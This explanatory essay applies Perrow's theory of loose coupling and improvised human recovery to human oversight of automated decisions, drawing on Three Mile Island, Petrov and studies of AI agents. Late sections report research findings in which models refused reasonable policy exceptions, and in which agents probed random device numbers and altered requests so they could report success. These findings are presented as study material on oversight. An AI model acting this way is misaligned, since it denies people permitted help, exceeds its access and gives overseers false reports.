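# Unplanned human correction in loosely coupled systems and the case for keeping people in automated decisions

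## What fortuitous intervention is and why it depends on loose coupling

A fortuitous intervention is a correction that people improvise from whatever is available when a system goes wrong in a way nobody planned for. It differs from a designed-in safeguard, which is a backup, buffer, limit or stop mechanism that someone planned before the system ran. For example, a hospital's emergency generator is a designed-in safeguard, but if it fails to start and a nurse lights the ward with a phone, using the phone is a fortuitous intervention.

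The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's study of industrial accidents, *Normal Accidents* (1999), first published in 1984. Perrow observed that people have a fair chance of finding "fortuitous recovery aids" in some systems and almost none in others. The difference depends mainly on coupling, which is how quickly and directly a change in one part of a system affects the others. A loosely coupled system has slack, meaning spare time, staff, money or equipment that people can use when something goes wrong, while a tightly coupled system has little or none. Perrow was writing about reactors, ships and chemical plants, but his observation also supports an argument for keeping people in automated decision-making, the use of software, from fixed rules to AI models, to reach or recommend decisions. A person may be able to correct a case that the software's designers did not foresee.

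### Interactive complexity and coupling

Perrow's theory concerns accidents in which several failures, often small, combine and defeat the safeguards. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. Tight coupling and interactive complexity make a system prone to them. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, hidden or hard to understand at the time.

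In a linear interaction, the opposite of a complex one, each step affects the next in a way everyone can see. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant. A breakdown in the middle of an assembly line will not interact unexpectedly with a breakdown near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so a failure can spread outside the order of production. Parts can also interact simply because they are close together. Perrow describes an oil tanker on the Mississippi that scraped a sunken wreck and tore its hull where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The damage had connected the cargo to the engine in a way that nobody had designed and the crew could not have known about.

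Perrow put the two properties on a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex and coupling from loose to tight. Four of his examples fall in its four corners.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can easily see what has happened, but they cannot isolate the part, and its failure causes others to fail. Failures spread just as fast in a nuclear plant, and they are also hard to understand while they are happening. At a post office, the stages of handling a letter are easy to understand, and a sorting room that falls behind can catch up the next day. Universities are full of unexpected interactions, but *Accidents, Normal* explains that these rarely do much harm because someone can stand in for an absent teacher or dean, students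 can take courses in various orders, and administrators can delay or retract a mistaken decision.

The chart has no units. Perrow placed each system by judgement, and he warned that even the most complex systems consist mostly of linear interactions. The two dimensions also overlap somewhat, since his lists of the marks of complexity and of tight coupling both include limits on substitution. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that tight coupling produces interactive complexity, because a part with many strong links to others has more ways of affecting them. The dam is a counterexample to any strict version of that claim, but someone judging a real system should still expect to find the two properties together fairly often.

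Complexity makes it hard for the person who has to step in to work out what is wrong, and tight coupling makes it hard for them to act in time even once they know.

### The six contrasts

Perrow broke coupling down into six contrasts. The table gives them in simplified wording, with an everyday example of each.

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delays** | The process cannot wait | The process can wait | A stew can stand while the cook answers the door. A soufflé cannot. |
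| **Order of steps** | Fixed | Changeable | A shopper can go to the bank before or after the chemist. An electrician has to wire a wall before the plasterer covers it. |
| **Methods** | One way to reach the goal | Several ways | A commuter whose train does not come can take a bus. An islander with a single ferry stays at home. |
| **Slack** | Little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff | Some to spare | A school with a free teacher can cover an absence. A one-person shop closes. |
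| **Buffers and redundancies** | Designed in | "Fortuitously available" | In a power cut a family may find camping lanterns in the garage. People in a stopped lift depend on whatever backup the builder installed. |
| **Substitutions** | Limited, and designed in | "Fortuitously available" | A baker without buttermilk can sour ordinary milk with lemon juice. A driver without petrol cannot use diesel. |

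The phrase "fortuitously available" occurs only in the last two rows, and the first four rows explain why it can occur there. In Perrow's account, tightly coupled systems allow little jury-rigging because their processes depend on time, their sequences do not vary, they offer one route to the goal and they have no slack. Someone who improvises a remedy needs time to notice the problem and think, usually has to do things out of order or by another route, and must make the remedy from something not already in use. If any of these conditions is missing, a good idea may fail, as it would if someone had two seconds to find a lantern in the garage.

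A fortuitous intervention is only partly luck. The spare part, the free hour or the colleague with the right knowledge is there by chance, but a person still has to recognize what would help and be in a position to use it. Loose coupling therefore makes recovery more likely but does not guarantee it.

Loose coupling can also make people careless. Ideally, a loosely coupled system has both designed-in and improvised safeguards. But Perrow noticed that designers of such systems tend to treat lucky recoveries as a safety margin and leave out even obvious safety devices. An organisation does the same when it counts on its staff to catch mistakes and so never builds a check that would catch them.

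Designers can partly choose how tightly a system is coupled. Air traffic control was once more tightly coupled than it is now. Dulac and colleagues describe how its designers divided the airspace into sectors with controlled handovers and kept ample distance between aircraft, so that controllers have time to correct their own mistakes before anyone is in danger. They think Perrow is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, which adds complexity. This is a fair criticism of his general outlook, but it does not fit everything he wrote. *Accidents, Normal* recommends that society abandon or scale back the most dangerous systems, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled. Perrow and Dulac and colleagues all accept that designers can create room for human correction, usually by giving up some speed or efficiency.

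### Three Mile Island

Perrow's theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident is also the best-known case of people improvising in a system that gave them very little room to do so.

Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Without that water, the generators carried less heat away from the reactor, so its cooling water grew hotter and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened, as designed. Eight seconds into the accident, the control rods dropped into the core and halted the nuclear reaction. Radioactive material in the core still produced about 6 percent of the earlier heat, enough to destroy the core if the water ran low.

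The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The operators thought the valve was shut because a light on the control panel had gone off. The light showed only what signal the valve had received, not its position.

Two minutes in, emergency pumps, a designed-in safeguard, started automatically and began to force about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. The reactor needed this water, but the operators saw the level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. They had been trained never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because pressure then becomes hard to control and parts of the plant may be damaged. So they shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. They had no gauge for the water level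 in the core, where water was turning to steam. The steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer, which made the system look full while the core was drying out.

Official investigators put much of the blame on the operators. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) is largely a reply to that verdict. He pointed out that some of the manufacturer's experts had shared the fear of going solid, and that the crew had to decide whether to cut back the pumps before anyone could tell what kind of leak it was. Later events partly support him, since neither cutting back the pumps nor keeping them on proved right for every leak. After the accident, the manufacturer issued new instructions that favoured keeping the pumps on. Operators at another plant followed them some months later, with dangerous results, and the manufacturer moved the instructions back towards the old version.

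In the usual account, someone from outside the original crew made the correction. *Accidents, Normal* credits "the insight of a fresh arrival some two hours into the accident" with saving the part of the core that did not melt. The remedy was to close a block valve, a second valve on the same line that could shut off the flow if the first one stuck. The block valve was a designed-in safeguard, but for two hours nobody thought to use it.

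It remains uncertain whose idea it was to close the block valve. The manufacturer's site representative recalled asking whether it was shut during a telephone conference soon after six o'clock. One of the operators testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but on another occasion testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. Being new to the situation was also not enough by itself. The plant's superintendent of technical support came in at about a quarter to five, saw that the pressurizer level was high and the pressure low, and was as baffled as the crew. It is plausible that a newcomer sees what a committed crew cannot, which is the lesson people usually draw, but this case is weaker evidence for it than the short version of the story suggests.

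Closing the valve did not end the accident. Nearly another hour passed before anyone turned the emergency pumps back up, and then only for 18 minutes. Water did not fully cover the core again until about half past ten. According to Perrow, more than half of the core melted.

Perrow reports that the staff then improvised again, putting two pumps into service to keep the coolant circulating, although neither was designed for core cooling or built to survive such intense radiation. One soon failed, and the other ran for days until the water could circulate without it. He may overstate how makeshift this was. If he meant the main reactor coolant pumps, forced flow from them was the preferred way to cool a core after an accident, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979), issued about three weeks later. The improvisation would then have been to run the pumps in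 conditions they weren't built for.

The plant belongs in the tightly coupled, complex corner of the chart. Its steam generators boiled dry in less than two minutes, while Perrow noted that the equivalent margin in reactors of other designs was 15 or 30 minutes. Improvisation helped, but it came late and saved only part of the core.

In September 1977, the type of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. According to the President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island, Davis-Besse was running at only 9 percent power, someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences. Three Mile Island was running at 97 percent. Lower power gave Davis-Besse more slack, but its crew also found the fault much sooner, so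 the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed to the milder outcome. It does show that coupling can depend on how hard people run a plant as well as on how they built it.

### Weick's loosely coupled organisations

Before Perrow wrote about loose coupling, the organisational theorist Karl Weick described schools as loosely coupled systems in an influential 1976 paper. The paper began as a report on a workshop held the year before. Weick (1988), in *Loose Coupling*, recalled that the participants were restless with theories that made organisations look more unified and responsive than they were. Weick was interested in how people and departments depend on one another, while Perrow later looked at how fast trouble spreads through a process. In a school, a teacher can change a lesson without consulting the teacher next door, and a bad lesson in one room does not spoil the lesson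 in the other.

In *Educational Organizations as Loosely-Coupled Systems*, Labaree sets out the advantages Weick saw in this arrangement. Each unit can adapt to its own circumstances. The organisation keeps a wider variety of solutions in use than it would if everyone had to work the same way, and a breakdown in one unit doesn't spread to the others. People have more freedom to decide things for themselves. Coordination also takes less time and money.

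Loose coupling also has drawbacks. American schooling has six levels, from the federal government down to the individual student, and each is partly insulated from the one above. This makes it hard for reformers at the top to change what happens in classrooms, and Labaree adds that good practice does not spread easily from one school to the next. Fortuitous interventions have the same problem, because a clerk or teacher who finds a clever way round a problem may solve it for one case while colleagues elsewhere go on struggling with it.

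The nuclear industry of the 1970s had the same weakness. Each plant was tightly coupled inside, but the plants, the manufacturer and the regulator were only loosely connected. Perrow describes how an engineer from the manufacturer investigated the incident at Davis-Besse and wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with similar equipment not to cut back the emergency pumps too soon. The memo went to the customer service division and stayed there for months. When someone finally asked a manager about it at the water cooler, the manager said in passing that it was okay, no problem, and the man who had asked could not tell what he meant. The company sent out the warning after Three Mile Island. Perrow wrote that "loose coupling muffles warnings", but he doubted that coupling the whole industry tightly would help, because every plant would then be overwhelmed by reports from all the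 others.

An organisation can be loose in one respect and tight in another, and Weick came to think that most are both at once. He also came to think it was a mistake to equate looseness with ineffectiveness, and admitted that his paper had produced more discussion than research. He did not present the benefits on his list as measured effects, so they are best read as reasonable expectations about loosely coupled organisations. Because an organisation can mix loose and tight coupling, we can infer little about a particular decision from the fact that the organisation as a whole is called "loosely coupled". A welfare office may have relaxed deadlines and plenty of experienced staff, and still use a payment system that cuts off a claimant's money overnight.

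### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop takes part in an individual automated decision before it takes effect, as when a loan officer reads an application and the software's recommendation before deciding. A human on the loop watches a running system and can interrupt it without approving each decision, like a supervisor who monitors automated trading and can suspend it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction between people actively integrated into a system's operation and supervisors who intervene only when necessary. But usage varies, and the paper also applies "human in the loop" to every arrangement in which a person has some input, even if they can only stop the system.

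They call that last arrangement "trivial monitoring", though they still consider the power to halt a process an important safety role. The person can let the process run or halt it, but their knowledge can't otherwise affect the result. In one of their examples, a driver who can only accept or reject a single route from a route planner is only monitoring. A driver who chooses among several routes has a real effect on the outcome, and one who works with the planner from the start, on where and when to travel as well as how, has a larger effect.

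A stop button is a designed-in safeguard, since someone had to foresee that stopping might be necessary. Pressing it can give people time for a fortuitous intervention, provided that the system can safely stand still, which a reactor cannot. At Three Mile Island, the nuclear reaction stopped within eight seconds, before the operators had done anything, but the accident went on for hours. The operators were on the loop, meaning that they watched automatic equipment and could interrupt it. They could also operate the valves and pumps themselves. They needed that power to close the block valve, but it had also let them cut back the emergency water two hours earlier.

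## Deciding what the person is there to correct

Someone with the power to put an automated decision right can also make it worse, so a case for keeping a person has to explain what that person could correct. Perrow's observation about loose coupling leads to the following argument:

1. No procedure can foresee every case.
2. In a loosely coupled system, people often have the time and means to improvise when an unforeseen case comes up.
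3. People can use knowledge about the case that the procedure does not take into account.
4. Therefore, taking people out of the process removes a way of recovering from its mistakes.

### Testing the argument

The claim that no procedure can foresee everything is familiar from the economics of contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* that most contracts are incomplete because people cannot think of every situation, and negotiating over all of them would cost too much. Sometimes a party also has a reason to leave a gap. For example, an athlete may not ask for an injury clause because asking would hint at an existing injury. Company policies and benefit rules have gaps for much the same reasons.

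This premise is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how often unforeseen cases occur. If only one case in a million is unforeseen, it may not be worth paying someone to wait for it. DiSorbo and colleagues cite research that found exceptions "surprisingly frequent" in modern business processes, but managers have to find out the rate in their own process. They could start by counting the cases that staff already settle outside the rules.

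The claim about time and means is true of only some decisions. A bank that holds a suspicious payment overnight gives its staff a chance to ring the customer. If the bank sends the money at once, the staff may have no way to get it back.

The third premise is only that people *can* use extra knowledge. A reviewer who gets the same form as the software may have none. People may also use knowledge that should not count, such as whether an applicant was polite.

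The conclusion follows from the premises, but it only gives managers a reason to keep people, which they must still weigh against the cost, the delay and the mistakes people make. An appeal process or a second automated check might provide the same recovery more cheaply. An office can also remove people from individual decisions but keep them in the process, by letting software decide every claim and having staff deal with complaints.

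### How people keep imperfect systems working

The physician Richard Cook thought that people correct complex systems all the time, not just in occasional rescues, as the argument so far might suggest. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998), a short treatise written with patient safety in mind, argues that complex systems always contain faults and keep running partly because people work around them. Cook writes that "people continuously create safety" by moving scarce resources to where they expect trouble, preparing ways to retreat, and watching for early signs that they should cut back. For example, a hospital manager who expects a bad night might call in an extra nurse before anything has gone wrong.

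If Cook is right, an organisation that removes its staff loses many small adjustments as well as the occasional rescue. It may not know about these adjustments beforehand, because nobody reports a problem that never developed. Counting formal overrides, in which a person departs from the software's decision or recommendation, would miss most of this work.

Cook offers no measurements, however, and his account supports the argument from unforeseen cases less than it seems to. He writes that these adjustments are often just a choice among well-rehearsed routines and only sometimes new inventions. Only the inventions are fortuitous interventions, and a designer could write down many of the routines and perhaps automate them.

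*Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) looks at where people in an automated process still use discretion, the authority to choose an outcome that the rules do not dictate. It builds on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state-owned industrial monopoly, whose rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers knew how to repair the machines, so they could decide how and when repairs took place, which gave them a good deal of power over everyone else.

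Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that discretion accumulates in the same way wherever it is unclear how an algorithm applies. They are writing about rule-based programs and classifiers trained on past data. Engineers can retrain such a system after a mistake, but it cannot revise its own criteria when a case has a new feature. Someone has to decide what to do with that case, so automation moves discretion without eliminating it.

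One of their examples is a system for allocating housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, which the political scientist Virginia Eubanks studied. One algorithm ranked applicants by need, using their answers to a questionnaire, and another matched them with available homes. Officials no longer chose who got a home, but the workers who collected the answers still had to decide how to record them. Workers at different agencies judged the same applicants differently, depending partly on the applicants' attitudes and partly on the workers' own ideas of how the system should work.

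Pääkkönen and colleagues recommend that designers look for these points of uncertainty, and even cultivate them, so that people can correct the algorithm's errors. The Los Angeles case is a reason for caution. The data collectors had discretion because the questionnaire left room for interpretation, not because anyone had judged them fit to decide who should be housed. Before adding a reviewer at the end of a process, managers should find out who already exercises judgement earlier in it, and on what grounds.

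### Four kinds of correction

The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that policymakers often require a person to be involved in a decision without saying what the person is for. Nobody can then tell whether the person is doing any good. They list nine possible roles. Some have little to do with getting the decision right, such as giving reasons to the people affected, slowing the process down, taking the blame or preserving a job. Two roles, the corrective and the resilience role, involve putting something right. They divide the corrective role into error, situational and bias correction.

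| | What has gone wrong | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Error correction** | The output is factually wrong | Evidence to check it against |
| **Situational correction** | The output suits the usual case but not this one | Knowledge of circumstances the system leaves out |
| **Bias correction** | The outputs are unfair to some group | Results from many cases, compared by group |
| **Resilience** | The automation has malfunctioned or broken down | Working controls and the skill to use them |

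Their example of missing error correction is MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud. It flagged people and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No human was involved in any of these steps. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong. Even when a human reviewer had taken part, 44 percent were wrong. Human review probably helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

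Situational correction is needed when the system has made no mistake by its own standards. Software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. This assumption is reasonable for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions or a patient at a clinic that has no blood. A physician who knows about the refusal or the shortage can adjust the estimate or choose another treatment.

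Crootof and colleagues illustrate bias correction with facial recognition, which researchers have found to be less accurate for Black women than for White men. They suggest that this disparity may be why lawmakers in the European Union and Colorado wanted a person to verify matches. A person who compares two photographs may well catch a bad match, but someone who sees one match at a time cannot tell that the system makes more mistakes with one group than with another. Correcting bias therefore also requires someone to study the overall results.

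A pilot who takes over when the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive is there for resilience. Whether the pilot needs to improvise depends on the failure, since airlines can train pilots for failures they expect.

The argument from unforeseen cases best supports keeping people for situational correction, and for resilience when nobody planned for the breakdown. It is a much weaker argument for keeping them for routine error correction. If an agency has a clerk check every fraud finding because it knows the software makes mistakes, the clerk is a planned safeguard, and the agency should judge the clerk by how many mistakes get through.

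### Stanislav Petrov's judgement

The most famous case of a person overruling an automated warning occurred on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The screen indicated one missile launch from the United States, then four more. The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported to higher command that the alarm was false.

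He was right. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensors, which registered it as the glow of rocket exhaust. This is a reconstruction, but it fits a Soviet commission's finding that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Petrov doubted the alert for several reasons that the software did not take into account. He believed the United States would begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense year, that false alarms were known to happen, and that the satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier. The crew could also look at the picture from the satellite's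 sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the strength of the alert made him suspicious, because the signal had passed 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure that was possible in the circumstances.

Some of Petrov's evidence was weaker than it sounds. Colleagues told him that radar had registered no missiles. But Forden and colleagues put the warning time at up to 15 minutes from ground radar and perhaps 30 from satellites, so ground radar would also have registered nothing for the first several minutes of a real attack. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, which wrongly suggested that the alarm was real. Petrov's knowledge of how a war would probably start was more useful than this technical check. According to him, the protocol told the duty officer to decide from the computer readouts, so he was relying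 on knowledge that it had left out.

Petrov had minutes at most. He told the BBC that no rule limited how long he could think, but that every second he spent left the country's leaders less time. He did not know for certain that he was right until 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

Podvig rejects most of the popular story, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm from his superiors, who would have retaliated. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, as far as the General Staff, and officers at several levels above Petrov would probably have recognised it as false without him. Even if they had believed it, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The order itself would normally have waited until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. Almost no documents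 are available, so Podvig had to rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but his account of the procedure is detailed and the popular version offers little evidence against it. He still admires Petrov, and told Korducki (2025), for *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that the decision took "courage and guts."

Soviet planners deliberately built in slack by planning to wait for explosions, which gave everyone from Petrov upwards some room to doubt a warning. If the planners had intended to launch on warning, Petrov's judgement would have mattered far more, and he would have had less time to make it. Podvig still considers nuclear command complex and tightly coupled on the whole, and he thinks operators can do only so much when it malfunctions.

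Petrov's case supports the premise that people can use context a procedure lacks, but it does not show that they reliably will. He later put the odds that he was right at 50-50, and he thought his colleagues, all professional soldiers used to obeying orders, would have passed the alarm on as real.

A less famous incident is better evidence that ordinary staff can do this. Podvig reports that in the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. The officers at one centre obeyed, but those at all the others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it.

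### Do we only remember the rescues?

Stories like Petrov's may make human intervention look better than it is, because people enjoy retelling rescues and soon forget the many interventions that did harm. When the tanker on the Mississippi caught fire, Perrow writes, the crew sprayed it with water, perhaps not realising that it was an oil fire, and the water spread the oil. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site ran the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He hadn't told his superiors, and a false warning of a Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff. According to Podvig, the army command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land.

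A person can also cause an accident by distrusting a machine for good reason. Crootof and colleagues describe the destroyer USS John McCain, whose new navigation system had proved error-prone. The captain switched it to manual mode, not knowing that this removed several safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. In August 2017 the ship turned unexpectedly. The crew thought they had lost the steering, and the ship collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors.

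Memory can also be biased against the people who intervene. Cook argues that everything operators do is a gamble, because they cannot be sure how it will turn out. After an accident, investigators who know the outcome tend to treat the gamble as a blunder, but when a gamble succeeds, hardly anyone notices that it was one. Investigators may therefore write hundreds of pages about a harmful intervention, while a clerk who quietly fixes a wrong address leaves no record.

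Famous rescues, harmful interventions and unrecorded corrections all bias the evidence, and nobody knows by how much. Anecdotes can show that people sometimes rescue a system and sometimes damage it, but not which happens more often. To find that out, an organisation has to count both in its own process.

### Does a person become an excuse for a bad system?

Perrow warns that designers who expect lucky remedies neglect obvious safeguards. His warning also applies to automated decisions, because adding a reviewer is often easier than repairing the software. According to Crootof and colleagues, policymakers often make a similar mistake when they regulate algorithms. They learn that an algorithm is bad at something people are good at, and add a person to the process without considering how the two will work together. Crootof and colleagues also cite Ben Green, who argues that requiring human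 oversight can make faulty government algorithms seem legitimate without fixing them.

After a class-action lawsuit, Michigan promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. But 44 percent of the findings that people had reviewed were wrong, so this promise alone could not have made the accusations trustworthy. The state also needed software that accused fewer innocent people, and a better way of reaching accused people before taking their money.

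The warning is a good reason not to rely on a person in place of safeguards, but not a reason to remove the person. Designers can build protection against every failure they can think of and still keep someone for the ones they cannot. They can also learn from each failure that person catches. Forden and colleagues report that the year after Petrov's false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using an extra satellite to watch the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that reflected sunlight could not produce a false signal in both views at once. Engineers also changed the system to filter out such reflections. With these changes, later duty officers would not have to be as sceptical as Petrov to avoid the same mistake.

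Cook warns that the measures organisations take after accidents usually make a system more complex and more tightly coupled. A company that requires three automated approvals after one bad refund may prevent another, but it may also prevent its staff from helping a customer in an unusual situation.

### What if the AI can improvise?

The argument for human correction arose when automation was rigid, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a customer's explanation, identify that a policy does not fit the case, and suggest another solution. If software can deal with unforeseen cases, people may lose their main advantage over it.

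DiSorbo and colleagues tested this with 303 people and thirteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They used six situations in which someone might reasonably make an exception to a policy, and varied how far each case broke the rule. In one, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, but a customer's shirt arrived torn. Of the people, 72.7 percent would have accepted the return, while the models refused the vast majority of the time. In another, a friend had asked for flour costing no more than $10, and the shop charged $10.01. The flour was bought by 92.3 percent of people, but GPT-4o, told to think about the consequences, declined because the friend might be upset.

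People also responded to the size of the exception. Most (59.6 percent) approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside a company's delivery area, but 90.6 percent refused one 15 miles outside. The models tended to refuse both, although Google's were more flexible than the rest.

DiSorbo and colleagues also tried three ways of making the models more flexible. Asking them to apply an ethical theory did not help, and asking them to reason step by step helped only a little. Further training on human decisions, together with people's explanations for them, worked much better. As few as 50 examples made OpenAI's models decide more like people, even in situations the examples did not cover. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) proposes a method that takes fewer resources, which is to instruct a model to reason about what a rule is for. Both projects aim to match human judgement, which is sensible for torn shirts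 but does not guarantee a good decision where most people would be wrong.

Human flexibility may not always be worth imitating. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger had been badly hurt in a car accident, and the judge had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which limited damages, or that of Nebraska, which did not. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state's law every time. The judges did so 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

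The judges may not all have been making mistakes. Some versions of the case required them to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which leaves room for judgement. Posner and Saran also discuss the view that judges rightly depart from the letter of the law to reach a just result. But the judges did not favour whichever party the researchers had made more sympathetic, so their rulings are hard to explain as mercy. In an earlier experiment, however, reported in Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), GPT-4o decided a war crimes appeal by following precedent, whereas 31 federal judges given the same materials had been more lenient towards a sympathetic defendant. People disagree about whether such leniency is justice or bias. Anyone who wants to keep a person for flexibility should find out which cases the person treats differently, and why.

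Models that carry out tasks with software tools can also improvise, with mixed results. In the test environment from *C-World* (2026), which deliberately introduces faults such as temporary outages, three leading models had recovery rates between 84 and 91 percent. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) describes a case in which a smaller model was given several ways to turn an essay into an audiobook, to be tried in order. The first failed because a file was missing, and the model never tried the others.

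Too much persistence can be worse than giving up. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) reports that when a command failed, the models it examined sometimes tried device numbers at random, which could have given them access to other people's devices. Some altered the user's request to report success. A person supervising such a system may improvise less and spend more time stopping the AI's bad workarounds.

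These results go out of date quickly. Posner and Saran found that only older models followed the law less often than the judges did, and noted that what was true months earlier no longer held for the newest models. An argument for human involvement based on something AI cannot do therefore needs checking against each new model. Three other possible advantages of involving a person depend less on that person being smarter than the machine.

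One reason to have a person review a model's decisions is that they may have information the model lacks. A physician who has talked to a patient may know that she would refuse a transfusion, but the model will not have this information unless someone records it. The reviewer's advantage shrinks as organisations record more information and give their models access to it. It disappears if the reviewer works from the same file as the model and has no time to ask anyone questions.

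A person may also be needed because the model lacks authority. A model may work out that a late claim deserves an exception and still lack permission to grant one. An organisation could give it that permission, so the limit comes from how people arrange the work rather than from what a machine can do. The organisation may have good reason to leave the authority with a person, who can answer for the decision afterwards. Crootof and colleagues add that holding people responsible is fair only if they have the power, information, judgement and time to decide.

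A person may also make different errors from the model's. A second model is a poor check on the first if both go wrong in the same cases. In the car accident experiment, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 both followed the law every time, so neither would have caught an unjust result produced by the law. The human judges disagreed with GPT-5 in nearly half the cases. But disagreement does not necessarily improve decisions, and if it is random it will spoil as many good ones as it corrects bad ones. Petrov's disagreement with the computer was useful because he had evidence that it had not used.

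## Judging whether there is time and room to intervene

A person who knows something the software doesn't can correct its decision only if there is still time and some way of changing the result. Anyone thinking of relying on a person can check this in advance:

1. List the harms a wrong decision could do. For each one, find the point after which nobody can undo it.
2. Judge how easily someone could notice the mistake and correct it.
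3. Estimate how long that person would need, and compare this with the time available.
4. If the time is too short, change the process to allow more, or build a safeguard that works without the person. Then repeat the steps, because the change may have introduced new ways to fail.

### Four indicators

For the second step, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes four indicators of whether operators could intervene before a malfunction becomes an accident.

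| Indicator | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Time delay** | Time between the AI's output and a significant effect | Order of magnitude, such as minutes or days |
| **Observability** | How well people can see what the system is doing | 0 (a complete black box) to 5 (trivial to understand) |
| **Human attention** | How much people watch the system when nothing seems wrong | Hours a day, or the time between checks |
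| **Correctability** | How easily an operator can deal with a failure | 0 (impossible) to 5 (trivial) |

The indicators were applied to a robot vacuum cleaner, to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, and to HAL 9000, the fictional computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

| | Time delay | Observability | Human attention | Correctability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
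| **Roomba vacuum cleaner** | Seconds | 3 | Weeks between checks | 5 |
| **Tay** | Seconds | 1 | Minutes | 2 |
| **HAL 9000** | Milliseconds | 1 | Weeks between checks | 0 |

Williams and Yampolskiy apply rules to the scores instead of adding them up, because a total would be misleading. A perfect off switch, for example, is useless if nobody checks the system for a month. If the delay is very short and either observability or attention is poor, the system needs an extra form of monitoring, unless its effects are trivial. If correctability is low and nobody can take the system offline, it needs a backup that does not use AI.

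Tay shows a difficulty with the last indicator. Twitter users manipulated the chatbot into producing hate speech, and Microsoft withdrew it. Williams and Yampolskiy say that switching Tay off had no practical downside, which by their definition should mean high correctability, yet they score its correctability 2. The low score makes more sense if it reflects the posts, which people had already read. How easily someone can stop a system is therefore worth judging separately from how easily they can undo what it has already done.

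Tay's operators were probably watching all the time, but they could not read every post. Hours of attention are a poor measure of a person's ability to intervene if that person cannot keep up with the work. More information does not always help either. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that a system that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading explanation.

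They also recommend repeating much of the analysis for each thing the AI controls. HAL's control of navigation is loosely coupled, because the crew plans manoeuvres well in advance, but its control of life support is tightly coupled. Similarly, a benefits system might send letters that staff can easily retract and also pass debts to a collection agency, which is hard to reverse.

The scores depend on judgement, and even careful assessors miss risks. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage. They then had to add a note about one that got caught in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, whom paramedics had to free.

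### The time condition

A delay of several hours is plenty for someone who needs ten minutes and useless for someone who needs a week. So the third step compares two lengths of time, both counted from the moment of the mistake. A person can prevent a harm only if:

*time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm*

Noticing includes any wait before someone looks at the case. Deciding includes getting permission, and acting includes the time before the correction takes effect.

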